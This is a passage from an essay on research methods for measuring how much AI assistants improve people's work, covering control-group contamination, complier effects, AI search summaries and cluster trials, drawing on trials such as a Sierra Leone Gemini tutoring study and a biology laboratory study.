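The other three approaches work better together. Researchers could set the tasks, have each participant do some with AI and some without in a short session, and pay enough that few people decline. This would still leave out long projects, and participants would be working on unfamiliar problems instead of their own code.

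METR does not appear to have tried this combination yet. *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, shows no new trial with an AI-free condition up to the end of November. The closest study is *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to speed up the same program for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. It had adopted fixed tasks but dropped the group without AI.

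### People who hardly use AI

Non-users give up nothing by joining a control group. The simplest approach is to match each existing AI user with a non-user who has the same job, age and experience, then compare the two groups. But people have reasons for not using AI, and those reasons may affect their work in ways that matching doesn't account for.

In the memo example, a regular user scores 75 with the new assistant and would have scored 60 if she had never used AI, a difference of 15 points. Suppose some non-users are confident writers who see no need for help and score 70, while others avoid new software and score 50. The two groups may have the same jobs, ages and experience. If three-quarters of the matched non-users are confident writers, they average 65 and AI appears to add 10 points. If three-quarters are software avoiders, they average 55 and AI appears to add 20. Without knowing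 the mix, a researcher can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Matching on a writing test taken without AI requires a score from before the regular user started using AI. She now scores only 52 without it, so matching on her current score would pair her with a non-user who also scores 52, and the comparison would give 23 points instead of 15.

People may also avoid AI because it would help them less. In METR's survey, respondents who used AI more reported larger gains from it. Practice may make AI more useful, or the people it helps most may choose to use it most. If the second explanation is even partly right, giving today's non-users an assistant would not produce the gains that today's users get.

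A randomized trial among non-users avoids the matching problem because both groups come from the same pool. But its result applies to non-users, who are untrained at first, like the newcomers in the memo example who gained 8 points on their first day instead of 15. Inexperience may also have held back the novices in the Active Site laboratory trial.

To make up for inexperience, researchers can let the treated group practise for some weeks and test both groups several times. If the gap is still growing at the last test, the trial has not yet measured the effect on practised users. The control group should spend the same time learning to use its own tools, or the result will include the benefit of training in general. Teaching everyone to use AI before random assignment would be simpler, but it would give the control group the prior exposure that the researchers were trying to avoid.

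### A tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

Places where few people use AI offer larger pools of inexperienced participants. In the autumn of 2025, Google and the education organisation Fab AI ran a trial in one such place, the Port Loko District of Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini assistant that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers, in two of their four weekly lessons. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

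After eight weeks of use, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a mathematics test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. This is an intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as assigned, however much each class used Gemini. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, equates it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that pupils in comparable countries usually gain 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, or from about two months to about three years of progress on the same conversion.

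The researchers compared the groups' mathematics and reading scores at the start, but not their earlier AI use, so the control pupils' inexperience with AI is an inference. It is reasonable because teachers described gaps in digital literacy, and pupils in control classes pressed them for access to Gemini.

The teachers are a bigger concern. All of them received five to six hours of training with Gemini before the draw, and many then taught both Gemini and control classes. The researchers told them not to use Gemini or its output outside the designated lessons, and the monitors, one at each school, recorded only two incidents, in which a control pupil sat in on part of a Gemini lesson. But 13 teachers in the focus groups described preparing lessons with Gemini, one of them "almost every blessed day". The monitors generally stayed outside the classrooms and could easily have missed a teacher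 using ideas from Gemini in a control lesson. If teachers did this and it helped the control pupils, the measured effect is too small. *Teaching with Gemini* makes the same point about spillover in general.

Pupils who missed the last test matter less. Of those who took the first test, 93.3% of the Gemini group and 90.7% of the control group also took the last one. To allow for this difference, Lee's method would remove about 20 of the 712 remaining Gemini pupils. If final scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, removing the 20 highest or 20 lowest scorers shifts the group's average by about 0.07. The estimate would then lie between roughly 0.19 and 0.32, a much narrower range than sampling error allows.

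Novices in the trial also changed how they used AI. In the first week, pupils were trying to build understanding or skills in 68% of conversations, weighted by length, and asking for solutions in 25%. By the third week, the share aimed at understanding or skills had reached 93%, and it stayed near or above 90% until the end. Teachers wrote the opening prompts, so they may have caused part of the change. Either way, a one-afternoon trial would have tested a way of using AI that the classes soon changed.

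Factors other than inexperience probably also limited what pupils gained. The estimated benefit was about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who began one standard deviation above the average in mathematics, but less than 0.06 for one who began the same distance below it. Nearly all of the gain came from Grade 8, where the effect was about 0.35. The Grade 7 estimate was slightly negative, at −0.08, but came from only 16 classes.

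Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, and the control pupils' scores barely changed over the term, so a tutor that adds 0.26 standard deviations there might add much less in a school where ordinary lessons already produce steady progress. The Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson structure, and teachers reported that children rushed to attend. A third group with the same devices and lesson plan, but with ordinary educational software, would have separated the effect of AI from the effects of these other changes.

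This comparison is close to the right one for an education ministry deciding whether to introduce AI lessons in similar schools, because the ministry would be buying the whole package for pupils who are new to it. The trial provides much weaker evidence about pupils who have used AI for years. The control group is also unlikely to stay untreated long enough to show what happens as the Gemini pupils gain experience. One teacher had already told the pupils still waiting for access that "maybe by second term, all of you will come inside".

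## Keeping AI assistants out of the control group

Finding people who can go without AI is not enough, as the teachers in Sierra Leone who prepared lessons with Gemini showed. Researchers also need to keep AI out of the control group's work and estimate how much got in anyway. Even a modest amount can double the sample size a trial needs.

### Measures against contamination

The Active Site laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), used most of the available measures. Its 153 novices, 77 in the AI group and 76 in the internet-only control group, could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

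Telling participants not to use AI is the simplest measure, and it may be enough for people with little reason to cheat. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran short surveys on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants. They suspected 4 of 50 participants of using AI when the survey didn't forbid it, and none of 50 when the survey asked people not to, but a difference that small would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Instructions also have to be specific, because many people don't think of a search engine as AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, told their control participants to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI-written overview.

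Supplying devices makes it easier for participants to follow the rules. Active Site gave its participants laptops and smartphones that they could use only during sessions, so nobody worked on a device already logged in to a chatbot. Supplying devices doesn't help much if participants keep their own phones with them.

Firewalls on the devices and on the network blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of, including AI overviews in search results. But a list of known tools goes out of date, and a network firewall has no effect on a personal phone that uses mobile data. The firewalls also didn't cover the 20 hours of each study day that participants spent elsewhere. For those hours, Active Site relied on instructions. It prohibited homework on the study's topics and told the control group not to get help from AI.

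Blocking can also make the control group less like real novices without AI. Active Site blocked email and messaging apps in both groups and let participants read online forums but not post on them. This kept participants from getting outside help that a real novice could get by emailing an expert or posting a question. If AI partly replaces that kind of help, the measured effect would be larger than it would be among people who were free to ask.

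Proctors can notice a participant using a phone that the firewall doesn't cover. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends direct observation in studies of this kind, although more for data collection and safety than to prevent cheating. Observation takes a lot of staff time in a long trial. Active Site ran a morning and an afternoon session, so one proctor watching only the control group's room would have needed about 310 hours. Proctors also learn who is in which group, which could influence any grading they do. At Active Site, only two coordinators knew the assignments, and they collected the participants' samples but left the grading to others.

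Logs can show afterward whether control participants used AI, but only on the device or in the program that keeps the logs. Active Site recorded which applications and websites participants used on the study's laptops. Zhang and colleagues logged every request to the AI models on their own platform, which would reveal a control participant who used those models but not one who opened ChatGPT in another browser. Online studies often record when a participant leaves the page. Xu and Malkin found that this alone was a poor sign of AI use, since people switch tabs for many reasons, and that copying a question and then pasting in a long answer from elsewhere was a much better one.

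Exit surveys can cover what happened at home if people answer honestly. Researchers can promise that admitting to AI use will not affect anyone's pay. Xu and Malkin made this promise, and none of their 150 Prolific participants admitted to using AI, although copying and pasting suggested that five of them had used it.

Asking more anonymously doesn't seem to uncover much more AI use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked 504 Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 workers saw two short lists of statements, one of which included a statement about using AI this way, and reported only how many in each list were true of them. The difference between the average counts with and without that statement estimates the share of workers it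 applies to, without identifying any of them. The estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different from the direct answers. The method is also far too imprecise for most trials. Its margin of error was about 4.5 percentage points with nearly 2,000 people and would be about 23 with 76 control participants.

The last measure is to give people less reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues gave their written tasks mostly to on-site staff, who earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) instead offered Argentine adults up to about $18, depending on performance, for an experiment designed to last 20 minutes. The maximum was more than 15 hours' pay at the local minimum wage. Performance pay encourages people to try hard, but it also rewards control participants who use AI without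 being caught. Hourly pay avoids this but risks lower effort.

Participants also have reasons besides pay to cheat. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and its control participants became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI would have helped them. The temptation to cheat may therefore grow during a long trial.

### Results of the Active Site trial

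When participants finished or left the trial, they were asked whether they had ever used an AI tool during the study. Of the 76 in the control group, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in up to a quarter of sessions), and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using one did not change any conclusion.

Taken literally, the question covers AI use for any purpose. Most participants were undergraduates, and it would be surprising if 65 people had avoided chatbots altogether for eight weeks. They probably took the question to mean use for the study's tasks, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but a future survey should say so. If all seven who didn't answer had used AI, the total would be 11 of 76, or 14%.

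Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to +6.9).

The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had little power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance would have required about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as the trial had.

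Less demanding outcomes were somewhat more favourable to AI. Among the three core tasks, the one with the most successes had a success rate of 68.8% in the AI group and 55.3% in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than for no effect.

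### How much AI gets into online studies

Researchers who recruit online can't supply devices or control the network. Cruces and colleagues had 1,174 people solve a realistic business problem and reply to an imaginary boss by email. They randomly chose who had an AI assistant on the page. They told everyone not to consult outside sources, and showed a reminder to anyone who left the page and came back.

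The researchers also saved a copy of each answer every minute to track its growth. They looked for AI use only among control participants who had left the page. They found direct evidence, such as emojis, characteristic formatting or pieces of a chatbot conversation, in 6% of the control group. They suspected another 7% because their answers had suddenly grown by more than 75 words, for a total of 13%.

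That total could be wrong in either direction, because someone who wrote in another program and pasted in the result would look like a cheater, while someone who read an answer off a phone and typed it in would not. The researchers set the 75-word threshold so that a quarter of the treated participants who used AI fell below it. The test for sudden growth would therefore also miss about a quarter of control participants who used AI in the same way.

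Page exits provide a rough check on the researchers' estimate. In the control group, 31% of participants left the page, compared with 19% of treated participants, who had no need to look for a chatbot elsewhere. If the 19% reflects ordinary distraction, about 12% of the control group left for some other reason, which is close to the estimate.

Sehgal and colleagues found much less AI use across online research as a whole. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, and matched the times of their messages to 712,930 study submissions. ChatGPT supplied or materially contributed to an answer in only 1% of submissions, although 68% of the workers used it this way at least once.

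The histories also suggest that people greatly under-report AI use. About 63% of workers in the accompanying survey used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those workers had used it on a study, the same share as among the donors, the overall share would be at least 43%, compared with the 11% to 14% that the survey found. Forgetfulness may explain some of the gap, since the donors averaged about 1,700 submissions each and many had used ChatGPT on only a few. The donors were also experienced workers, so the same rate may not apply to newer ones.

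The 1% figure is a poor guide for planning an uplift study. It is an average across more than 127,000 studies, many of which probably gave people little reason to ask a chatbot. AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and uplift studies tend to be both. The histories also covered only ChatGPT, while 76.5% of the donors used at least one other AI service more than once a month. The 13% that Cruces and colleagues found on a demanding writing task is a more realistic starting point.

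The platform can matter even more than the task. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, Xu and Malkin suspected 84% of participants of using AI, compared with 8% for the same survey on Prolific. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5%, and 29% of the answers were then useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. The keystroke record was also missing for 14% of participants, who may have tampered with the page.

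Workers on Prolific face little penalty if they are caught using AI. Among submissions that researchers had either paid for or rejected, Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 in which a worker had used ChatGPT against the study's instructions. The researchers had approved and paid for all 60. However, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding them would cut the overall rate of AI-assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A trial could therefore give candidates a monitored practice task that prohibits AI and invite only those who comply. Screening them before random assignment keeps the two groups comparable. But heavier ChatGPT users were more likely to use it on studies, so the trial would end up with lighter users and its results would apply mainly to them.

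### How contamination dilutes the effect

In the trial by Cruces and colleagues, 84% of the treatment group used the assistant, and an estimated 13% of the control group used AI against the rules. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of people, so about 13% of the treatment group would have used AI even if assigned to the control group, and about 16% of the control group would have ignored the assistant if offered it. Assignment doesn't change what either kind of person does, so their average scores are the same in both groups and cancel out when the groups are compared.

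That leaves 71% who use AI if they are assigned to it and otherwise don't. Statisticians call them compliers, and the average effect of AI on them is the complier effect. The whole difference between the groups comes from them:

intention-to-treat effect = complier effect × (share using AI in the treatment group − share using AI in the control group)

If the groups differ by 0.50 standard deviations, the complier effect is

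0.50 ÷ (0.84 − 0.13) = 0.50 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.70 standard deviations.

Contamination also increases the number of participants a trial needs, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Detecting an effect at 71% of its full size takes 1 ÷ 0.71², or about two, times as many participants. If AI improves compliers' scores by 0.30 standard deviations, a trial with perfect compliance needs about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while a trial with these rates of AI use needs about 346.

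| AI use, treatment group | AI use, control group | Difference | Observed effect if the complier effect is 0.70 | Sample needed, relative to perfect compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0.70 | 1 |
| 97% | 5% | 92 points | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| 84% | 13% | 71 points | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 84% | 30% | 54 points | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| 84% | 50% | 34 points | 0.24 | 8.7 |

Only the difference between the two groups' rates of assistant use matters here. Persuading another 10% of the treatment group to use the assistant helps as much as stopping 10% of the control group from using it, and is probably easier.

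The second row of the table is close to the Active Site trial, where 75 of the 77 people in the AI group used the models and 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to using AI. Adjusting for this raises the upper end of the confidence interval from 6.9 percentage points to 7.5, or to 8.3 if the seven control participants who gave no answer also used AI. The researchers had planned for an effect of 21.6 points. For contamination to shrink that to 6.9, about two-thirds of the control group would have had to use AI secretly and benefit from it as much as the AI group did. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the trial's result.

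The formula assumes that the draw affects scores only by changing who uses AI. This assumption fails if a control participant is disappointed with the draw and stops trying, or if a tutorial teaches the treatment group something useful about the task. (Cruces and colleagues gave a tutorial but kept its exercise simple and unrelated to the task.) The formula also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned to do, and that one participant's use of AI doesn't affect another's score.

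AI must also help the people who cheat as much as it helps their counterparts in the treatment group, or the two sets of scores won't cancel out. Cruces and colleagues gave the treatment group an assistant based on GPT-4.1, with the report for the task already loaded. If a control participant had a better model at home, the formula underestimates the complier effect. It overestimates the effect if control participants got less help because they pasted in only part of the report.

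Finally, the accuracy of the calculation depends on the estimates of AI use. If 25% of the control group had used AI instead of 13%, the same observed effect of 0.50 would imply a complier effect of 0.85. A study should therefore report a range of complier effects based on the lowest and highest plausible rates of contamination.

Cruces and colleagues mention this kind of adjustment but report the intention-to-treat effects, because they wanted to know what access to AI does. Access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among more educated ones. Adjusting for their estimates of AI use would give complier effects of about 1.77 and 1.17. The less educated group's gain is about one and a half times the other group's by both measures, since the difference in AI use between participants with and without access was nearly the same in each group (70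 and 71 percentage points).

The intention-to-treat effect is often the right figure for an employer deciding whether to offer an assistant, since some staff will ignore it and others will already be using their own. Someone who wants to know how AI affects its users needs the complier effect. But that effect applies only to compliers, so it leaves out people who can't resist using AI, and they may well be the ones who benefit from it most.

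### Why dropping the cheaters doesn't work

Removing the control participants who used AI and comparing the rest with the treatment group breaks the balance that random assignment created. The treatment group still includes people who would have used AI even if they had been assigned to the control group. Nobody can identify them, because everyone in the treatment group was allowed to use AI.

Suppose the memo trial has 100 regular users in each group. Each group would average 52 points without AI and 75 with the new assistant, an effect of 23 points. Everyone in the treatment group uses the assistant, and so do 20 people in the control group. If those 20 are weaker writers, they might average 40 without AI and 65 with it, while the other 80 average 55 and 77.5. If they are stronger writers, they might average 72 and 87, while the others average 47 and 72.

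| Who cheats | Intention-to-treat effect | Difference after dropping the cheaters | Complier effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker writers | 18 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Stronger writers | 20 | 28 | 25 |

Dropping the cheaters understates AI's effect if the weaker writers cheated and overstates it if the stronger writers did, because the remaining control group no longer matches the treatment group. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by 0.8 gives the correct complier effect in both cases. This requires estimating how many control participants cheated, without identifying them.

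Control participants who cheat by using AI seem to differ from those who don't. Cruces and colleagues estimated that 15% of the more educated control participants used AI, compared with 11% of the less educated. Since the more educated participants also scored higher without AI, dropping those suspected of using it would have tended to lower the control group's average ability slightly.

Regrouping participants by what they actually did causes the same problem. A Quebec trial of prostate cancer screening reported 62% fewer deaths from the disease when it compared men who had been screened with men who hadn't. *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* points out that comparing the groups as assigned showed no significant effect. Many men in the trial didn't follow their assignment, so that comparison may have missed a real benefit. But men who turn up for screening may also be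 healthier or more careful than men who don't, and we can't tell how much of the 62% is due to that difference.

An analysis without the people who admitted to using AI can still be a useful check, as it was at Active Site, where it left out only four people. It shouldn't replace the comparison of all participants by the group they were assigned to.

### A trial in which most of the control group got the treatment

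Another prostate cancer trial tested a treatment that was already in everyday use. Between 1993 and 2001, the US Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial randomly assigned 76,693 men aged 55 to 74 to annual screening or to their usual care. The screening included a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can indicate cancer. Any man in the control group could ask his own doctor for the same test. According to *Prostate-specific antigen-based screening*, 44% of the men had already had at least one PSA test before being assigned to a group.

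After 13 years, the death rate from prostate cancer was slightly higher with screening than without it, at 3.7 versus 3.4 deaths per 10,000 men per year. *Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports a ratio of 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.36. The trial was one reason a US government advisory panel recommended against PSA screening in 2012. Screening then fell by 18%, according to *Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Active Surveillance of Prostate Cancer*.

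Estimates of contamination rose over time. *Prostate-specific antigen-based screening* estimates that 40% to 52% of the control group received PSA screening. Jonathan Shoag and colleagues later found that over 90% had had a PSA test outside the trial. To see how this affects a result, suppose screening prevents 30% of deaths from prostate cancer and every man in the screening group is screened. If half of the control group is also screened, the trial would find about 18% fewer deaths in the screening group. If 80% to 90% of the control group is screened, it would find only 4% to 8% fewer.

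The trial's most recent report, from 2019, found 7% fewer, with a confidence interval from 19% fewer to 8% more. Contamination had left the trial unable to distinguish a true reduction of 30% from no effect, despite its enormous size.

Dividing by the difference in use can't correct the results of such a trial. *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer* reports that PSA testing was more common in the control group than in the screening group. The difference in use would then be negative, and the formula would give a meaningless answer. Counting the men who were ever tested also treats one test the same as six annual tests. A study of AI would have the same problem if it counted one question to a chatbot the same as an afternoon of drafting.

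Researchers turned to statistical modelling instead. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* reports that, with less contamination, the PLCO results would have been consistent with 27% to 32% fewer deaths from prostate cancer. The models bring the trial's results roughly into line with those of a large European trial that did find a benefit. But this conclusion depends on modelling assumptions that a clean comparison between two randomized groups would not need.

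A later British trial, CAP, planned for contamination by assuming in its power calculation that fewer than 20% of the control group would be screened. *Prostate-specific antigen testing and opportunistic prostate cancer screening* estimates that 23% of comparable men in England would have had a screening test within ten years. A larger problem was that 60% of the men assigned to screening never received it. Even using a lower estimate of 10% to 15% for screening in the control group, the two groups' screening rates differed by only 25 to 30 percentage points. A trial with that difference needs 11 to 16 times as many participants as one in which everyone follows their assignment.

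## Handling AI-shaped sources, colleagues and classmates

Blocking chatbots stops control participants from deliberately using AI, but they can still be exposed to it through search results, web pages and colleagues' advice. An "internet-only" control condition allows these sources, so researchers who check logs and exit surveys only for chatbot use will miss this exposure.

### AI answers in search results

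For some searches, Google puts an AI Overview, a summary written by its Gemini model, on the results page. How often a summary appears depends heavily on what people search for. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the ordinary browsing of American adults in January and February 2026 and found that 42% of their searches triggered one. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 queries from Google's public list of trending searches in March and April 2026, and only 13.7% did. Few of those queries were questions, but 64.7% of the questions triggered a summary, compared with 9.5% of the other queries.

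Google has also become more likely to answer a given search with AI. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so changes in what people search for could not affect the result. In the United States, the share with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a study of real browsing, found AI summaries on only 18% of the searches that 900 people made in one month of early 2025.

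Control participants working on a research task probably ask a lot of questions, so they are likely to see AI summaries on well over half of their searches unless something prevents it. A pilot would give a better figure for the particular task. The summaries may lower scores as well as raise them. Xu and colleagues split the summaries they studied into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of them.

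Some participants may end up using a chatbot without leaving Google. Google's AI Mode replaces the list of results with a conversation, and it accounted for 6.8% of searches in one analytics firm's October data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

### AI-written web pages

Hiding AI answers doesn't remove AI from the pages people read instead. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran them through software that detects AI writing. They corrected for the human text it wrongly flags and the AI text it misses.

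Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported only 10% for English-language pages in July, using the same archive and one of the same detectors. Language doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. A more likely explanation is that Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages the detector flagged, without correcting for its errors. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text.

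Both studies found much less AI text on university and government sites. Bestvater and colleagues put it at about 1% of those sites' pages. That is not far above the 0.2% to 0.6% that the same detector flagged in 2021 and 2022, and nearly all of those earlier flags must have been mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the web's most heavily linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked.

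What participants read depends on what a search engine shows them. For *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) searched Bing in 2025 for 10,000 titles of how-to articles. In 43.8% of these searches, at least one of the top ten results led to a site whose text was mostly machine-written. This is a lower bound, since their method recognised none of the 67 test sites they built in September 2026 with the latest version of a commercial AI website builder.

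These figures measure exposure to AI text, not its effect on a control group's results. A machine-written guide to growing cells may give the same advice as the human-written guide it replaced, or worse advice, so researchers can't correct an uplift estimate by multiplying it by the share of AI pages.

### Agarwal and Sen's experiment

Agarwal and Sen tested whether researchers can remove AI summaries from people's everyday searches. They recruited 1,065 American adults through Prolific, all of whom used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. It changed nothing for the 396 people in the control group, who therefore kept the AI summaries. For another 374, it deleted the summary from each results page and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode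 whenever they searched.

| Searches that triggered a summary | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary links, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38%. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches where Google had no summary to show, as they should if the extension changed nothing else. The whole effect came from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Hiding the summaries did not noticeably change how often people searched.

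About 93% of the people in these two groups stayed active for the full two weeks, and the groups lost participants at similar rates. More than 95% noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure, and both groups gave similar ratings for the ease and quality of their searches. The AI Mode group lost far more people. Some of them installed another extension to get back to plain results, so Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison with that group as exploratory.

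The experiment is encouraging for anyone who needs a control group without AI answers. METR's developers knew what they were giving up and avoided tasks because of it, but people who lose only the summaries mostly don't notice, so they have little reason to drop out or cheat. Testing such an extension also needn't be expensive. In their registration of the trial, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks.

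But they measured clicks, not how well anyone did a task, so their results don't show how much summaries raise a control group's scores. Their extension had no effect on phones. Their participants were also browsing freely, whereas someone who has spent three hours on a hard question has more reason to look for a missing answer. People without summaries also read more web pages, some of them written with AI, so hiding the summaries replaces one kind of AI exposure with a smaller amount of another.

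### Ways to clean up the sources

Google doesn't let users turn the summaries off. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* points them to the "Web" filter that Zhang and colleagues used, but users have to select it after each search. An extension or a firewall doesn't rely on participants remembering to do this, but someone has to maintain it. Xu and colleagues had to locate summaries by their icon because Google keeps changing the code of its results page. Researchers should save a copy of each results page so they can check afterwards whether the blocking worked.

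Hiding summaries is also the wrong choice for some studies. Suppose memo writers score 60 with plain search, 63 with search that includes AI summaries, and 75 with an assistant. For a company deciding whether to buy the assistant, the gain is 12 points, because its staff will have the summaries anyway. Someone interested in the effect of AI as a whole would want a figure closer to the 15-point gain over plain search.

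A researcher who also wants to avoid AI-written pages might limit searches to pages from before 2022, but search engines' date filters are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, setting it to return only pages from before each question was asked. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page directly revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

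Most of the leaks have simple causes. Site owners update old pages, so a missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Old articles link to new ones in the margin, and some pages show the wrong date. With a cutoff in 2021, the year used in OpenAI's weapons baseline, 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information. El Lahib and colleagues looked for later facts rather than AI text, but a page revised since 2022 may contain both.

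Even if a date filter excluded every later page, the search engine would still apply today's ranking to the pages that remain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to the years before 2022. The top results feature material that probably wasn't prominent until the 2023 attack on Israel made the date famous.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies of the web instead, although they didn't test them. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, but researchers would have to build their own search engine for it, because ranking the old pages with today's Google would bring later knowledge back in. They would also lose whatever a text archive doesn't hold, such as videos. In the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any AI model.

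More seriously, an archived web removes recent facts along with AI text. If the memo is about current regulation, a writer with the web of 2021 might score only 50, while a writer with today's web and no summaries might score 60. The assistant would then appear to add 25 points instead of 15. The extra 10 points come from knowledge of events since 2021, which people would also have had in a world without AI. A third group with today's web would reveal the 10-point gap but not its cause, since today's web contains both newer human knowledge and AI-written text. Tasks whose answers haven't changed since 2021 avoid most of the problem. An archive may suit a test against OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but the framework refers to that year's "tools" without making clear whether they include the web's contents.

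Closed tasks give researchers the most control. Both groups receive the same packet of documents, which the researchers have checked or taken from before 2022, and the control group has no internet access. But nobody has to search for sources, so if an assistant saves an analyst an hour of searching and half an hour of writing, a closed task can detect only the half hour. Researchers who choose the documents well also do part of the control group's work for it.

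### Colleagues and classmates

Researchers can't filter AI help out of conversations the way they can filter it out of a search page. There is little evidence on how much of this help passes between people. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports on a trial that randomly gave workers at many large firms access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Work patterns differed little between workers with many close colleagues who also had Copilot and workers with few. This suggests small spillovers, but the trial measured how people spent their time, and a colleague's tip could improve someone's work without changing how they spend their time.

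*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers who began using AI to write with researchers who did not. It estimates that AI-assisted writing raised output in 2025 by about 81% when the comparison group excludes researchers with earlier links to future AI users, and by 88% when it excludes everyone ever linked to an AI user. The higher estimate is consistent with AI users having helped their collaborators, but dropping those collaborators also changes who is in the comparison group. The paper acknowledges that these exclusions do not bound the size of this spillover.

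Spillovers can also be harmful. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) describes an experiment in which using AI for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. The experiment measured intentions, not behaviour. If people act on those intentions, colleagues without AI might lose conversations they used to learn from, or they might gain time from fewer interruptions.

The usual remedy is a cluster trial, which randomizes whole classes, teams or sites so that people who talk to one another are in the same group. The clusters have to be large enough to contain the spillover. The Sierra Leone trial randomized classes, but many teachers taught both treatment and control classes and could carry ideas from one to the other. Randomizing schools would have prevented that.

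Larger clusters cost precision, because people in the same cluster tend to resemble one another and each additional person provides less new information. Compared with randomizing individuals, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between clusters. Take 1,000 pupils in 40 classes of 25, with *ρ* = 0.2. The factor is 5.8, so the trial is about as precise as one that randomizes 172 individual pupils. If the same pupils attend ten schools of 100 and *ρ* = 0.15, the factor is nearly 16 and the equivalent number falls to 63. Adjusting for earlier test scores would recover part of the loss. A cluster trial also needs whole teams to agree to work without AI, and one reluctant manager can remove a dozen people at once.

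### Separating the direct effect from the spillover

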